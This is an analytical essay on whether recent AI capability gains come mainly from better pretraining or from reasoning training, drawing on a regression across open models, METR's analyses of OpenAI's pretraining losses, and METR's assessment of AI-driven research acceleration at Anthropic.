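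The study also found that models could apply a skill in an unfamiliar context only if pretraining had included some exposure to that context, though a small amount was enough. Suppose a model has learned a kind of calculation from word problems about shops. Reinforcement learning might extend it to problems about laboratories, but only if pretraining had included a few of those. This resembles the earlier finding that reinforcement learning could combine skills into longer chains once a model had seen a few worked combinations.

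Such interactions make it impossible to divide the credit neatly. Imagine these success rates on a set of long tasks:

| | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker base model | 10% | 20% |
| Stronger base model | 20% | 60% |

Using both reasoning training and a stronger base model raises the success rate by 50 points. Leaving out either one reduces that gain by 40 points, so 80% of the gain could be attributed to each, for a total of 160%. Whichever change a developer makes second will appear to have caused most of the gain.

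Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to divide the credit statistically for 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each base model and fitted a formula of the form

$$\text{Index score} = a - bL + ct$$

where L is the loss and t is the release date. The coefficient c shows how fast scores rise among models with equally good bases. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that progress would have happened without any improvement in the base. Measuring loss on code, web pages or other text gave much the same answer, which eases the worry that OpenAI tested only on code.

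This gives pretraining a far larger role than the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 does. Open developers may have had weaker base models in early 2025 and more to gain from improving them. All 19 models had reasoning training, so the result doesn't show how much models gained when developers first introduced it. The formula also sums the two contributions, which assumes that a better base model adds the same number of points however good the later training is. That assumption would be false if the two interact.

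Even if the ingredients interact strongly, though, we can tell what caused a change when only one of them changed. Pachocki argues that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates, and Raschka describes pretraining as the foundation for later gains from reinforcement learning. Both can be right even if pretraining didn't cause the speed-up. By May 2024, OpenAI had a base of roughly o3's quality, and the horizon was 9 minutes. Less than a year later, after different training and with much more thinking, the horizon was 94 minutes. The same later training might have achieved little on a much weaker base, but the quality of the base was roughly the same in both cases.

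### What changed in 2026

Pretraining has changed a great deal since early 2026. METR's analysis of the 13 models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fits two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Better pretraining probably explains a good part of the recent progress in reasoning, including some of GPT-6 Astra's improvement at answering without a chain of thought.

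That doesn't mean it explains the progress of 2024 and 2025. To explain the sudden fall, the forum writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. If gw is right, OpenAI's horizons grew rapidly in the years when the company was failing to scale up pretraining.

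The recent improvement doesn't always require enormous training runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is under a tenth of what the old trend implied for GPT-5 in 2025.

Anthropic's progress has also sped up, but the causes are harder to identify. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data about pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute. METR also interviewed about 15 employees during an 11-week investigation (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since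 October 2025*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing research, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

Both the size and the cause of the acceleration are uncertain. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the argument.

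A rival explanation would make the Anthropic data relevant to reasoning training after all. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist looks at each company's best models separately. OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning may have caused both speed-ups, with Anthropic's coming a year after OpenAI's.

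Anthropic had offered a model with extended thinking since February 2025, so the cause would have to be a large increase in this training rather than its introduction. That is possible, and METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 is consistent with it. Testing this would require knowing how much reinforcement learning Anthropic did each month and whether the amount jumped before the scores did.

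METR's estimate can't show what drove progress from March 2024 to October 2025, because it uses that period as the baseline for measuring later progress. AI systems that do research can also improve pretraining, reinforcement learning and scaffolds at the same time. Even a complete breakdown of Anthropic's gains in 2026 wouldn't show which of these had mattered two years earlier, when AI did far less of the research.
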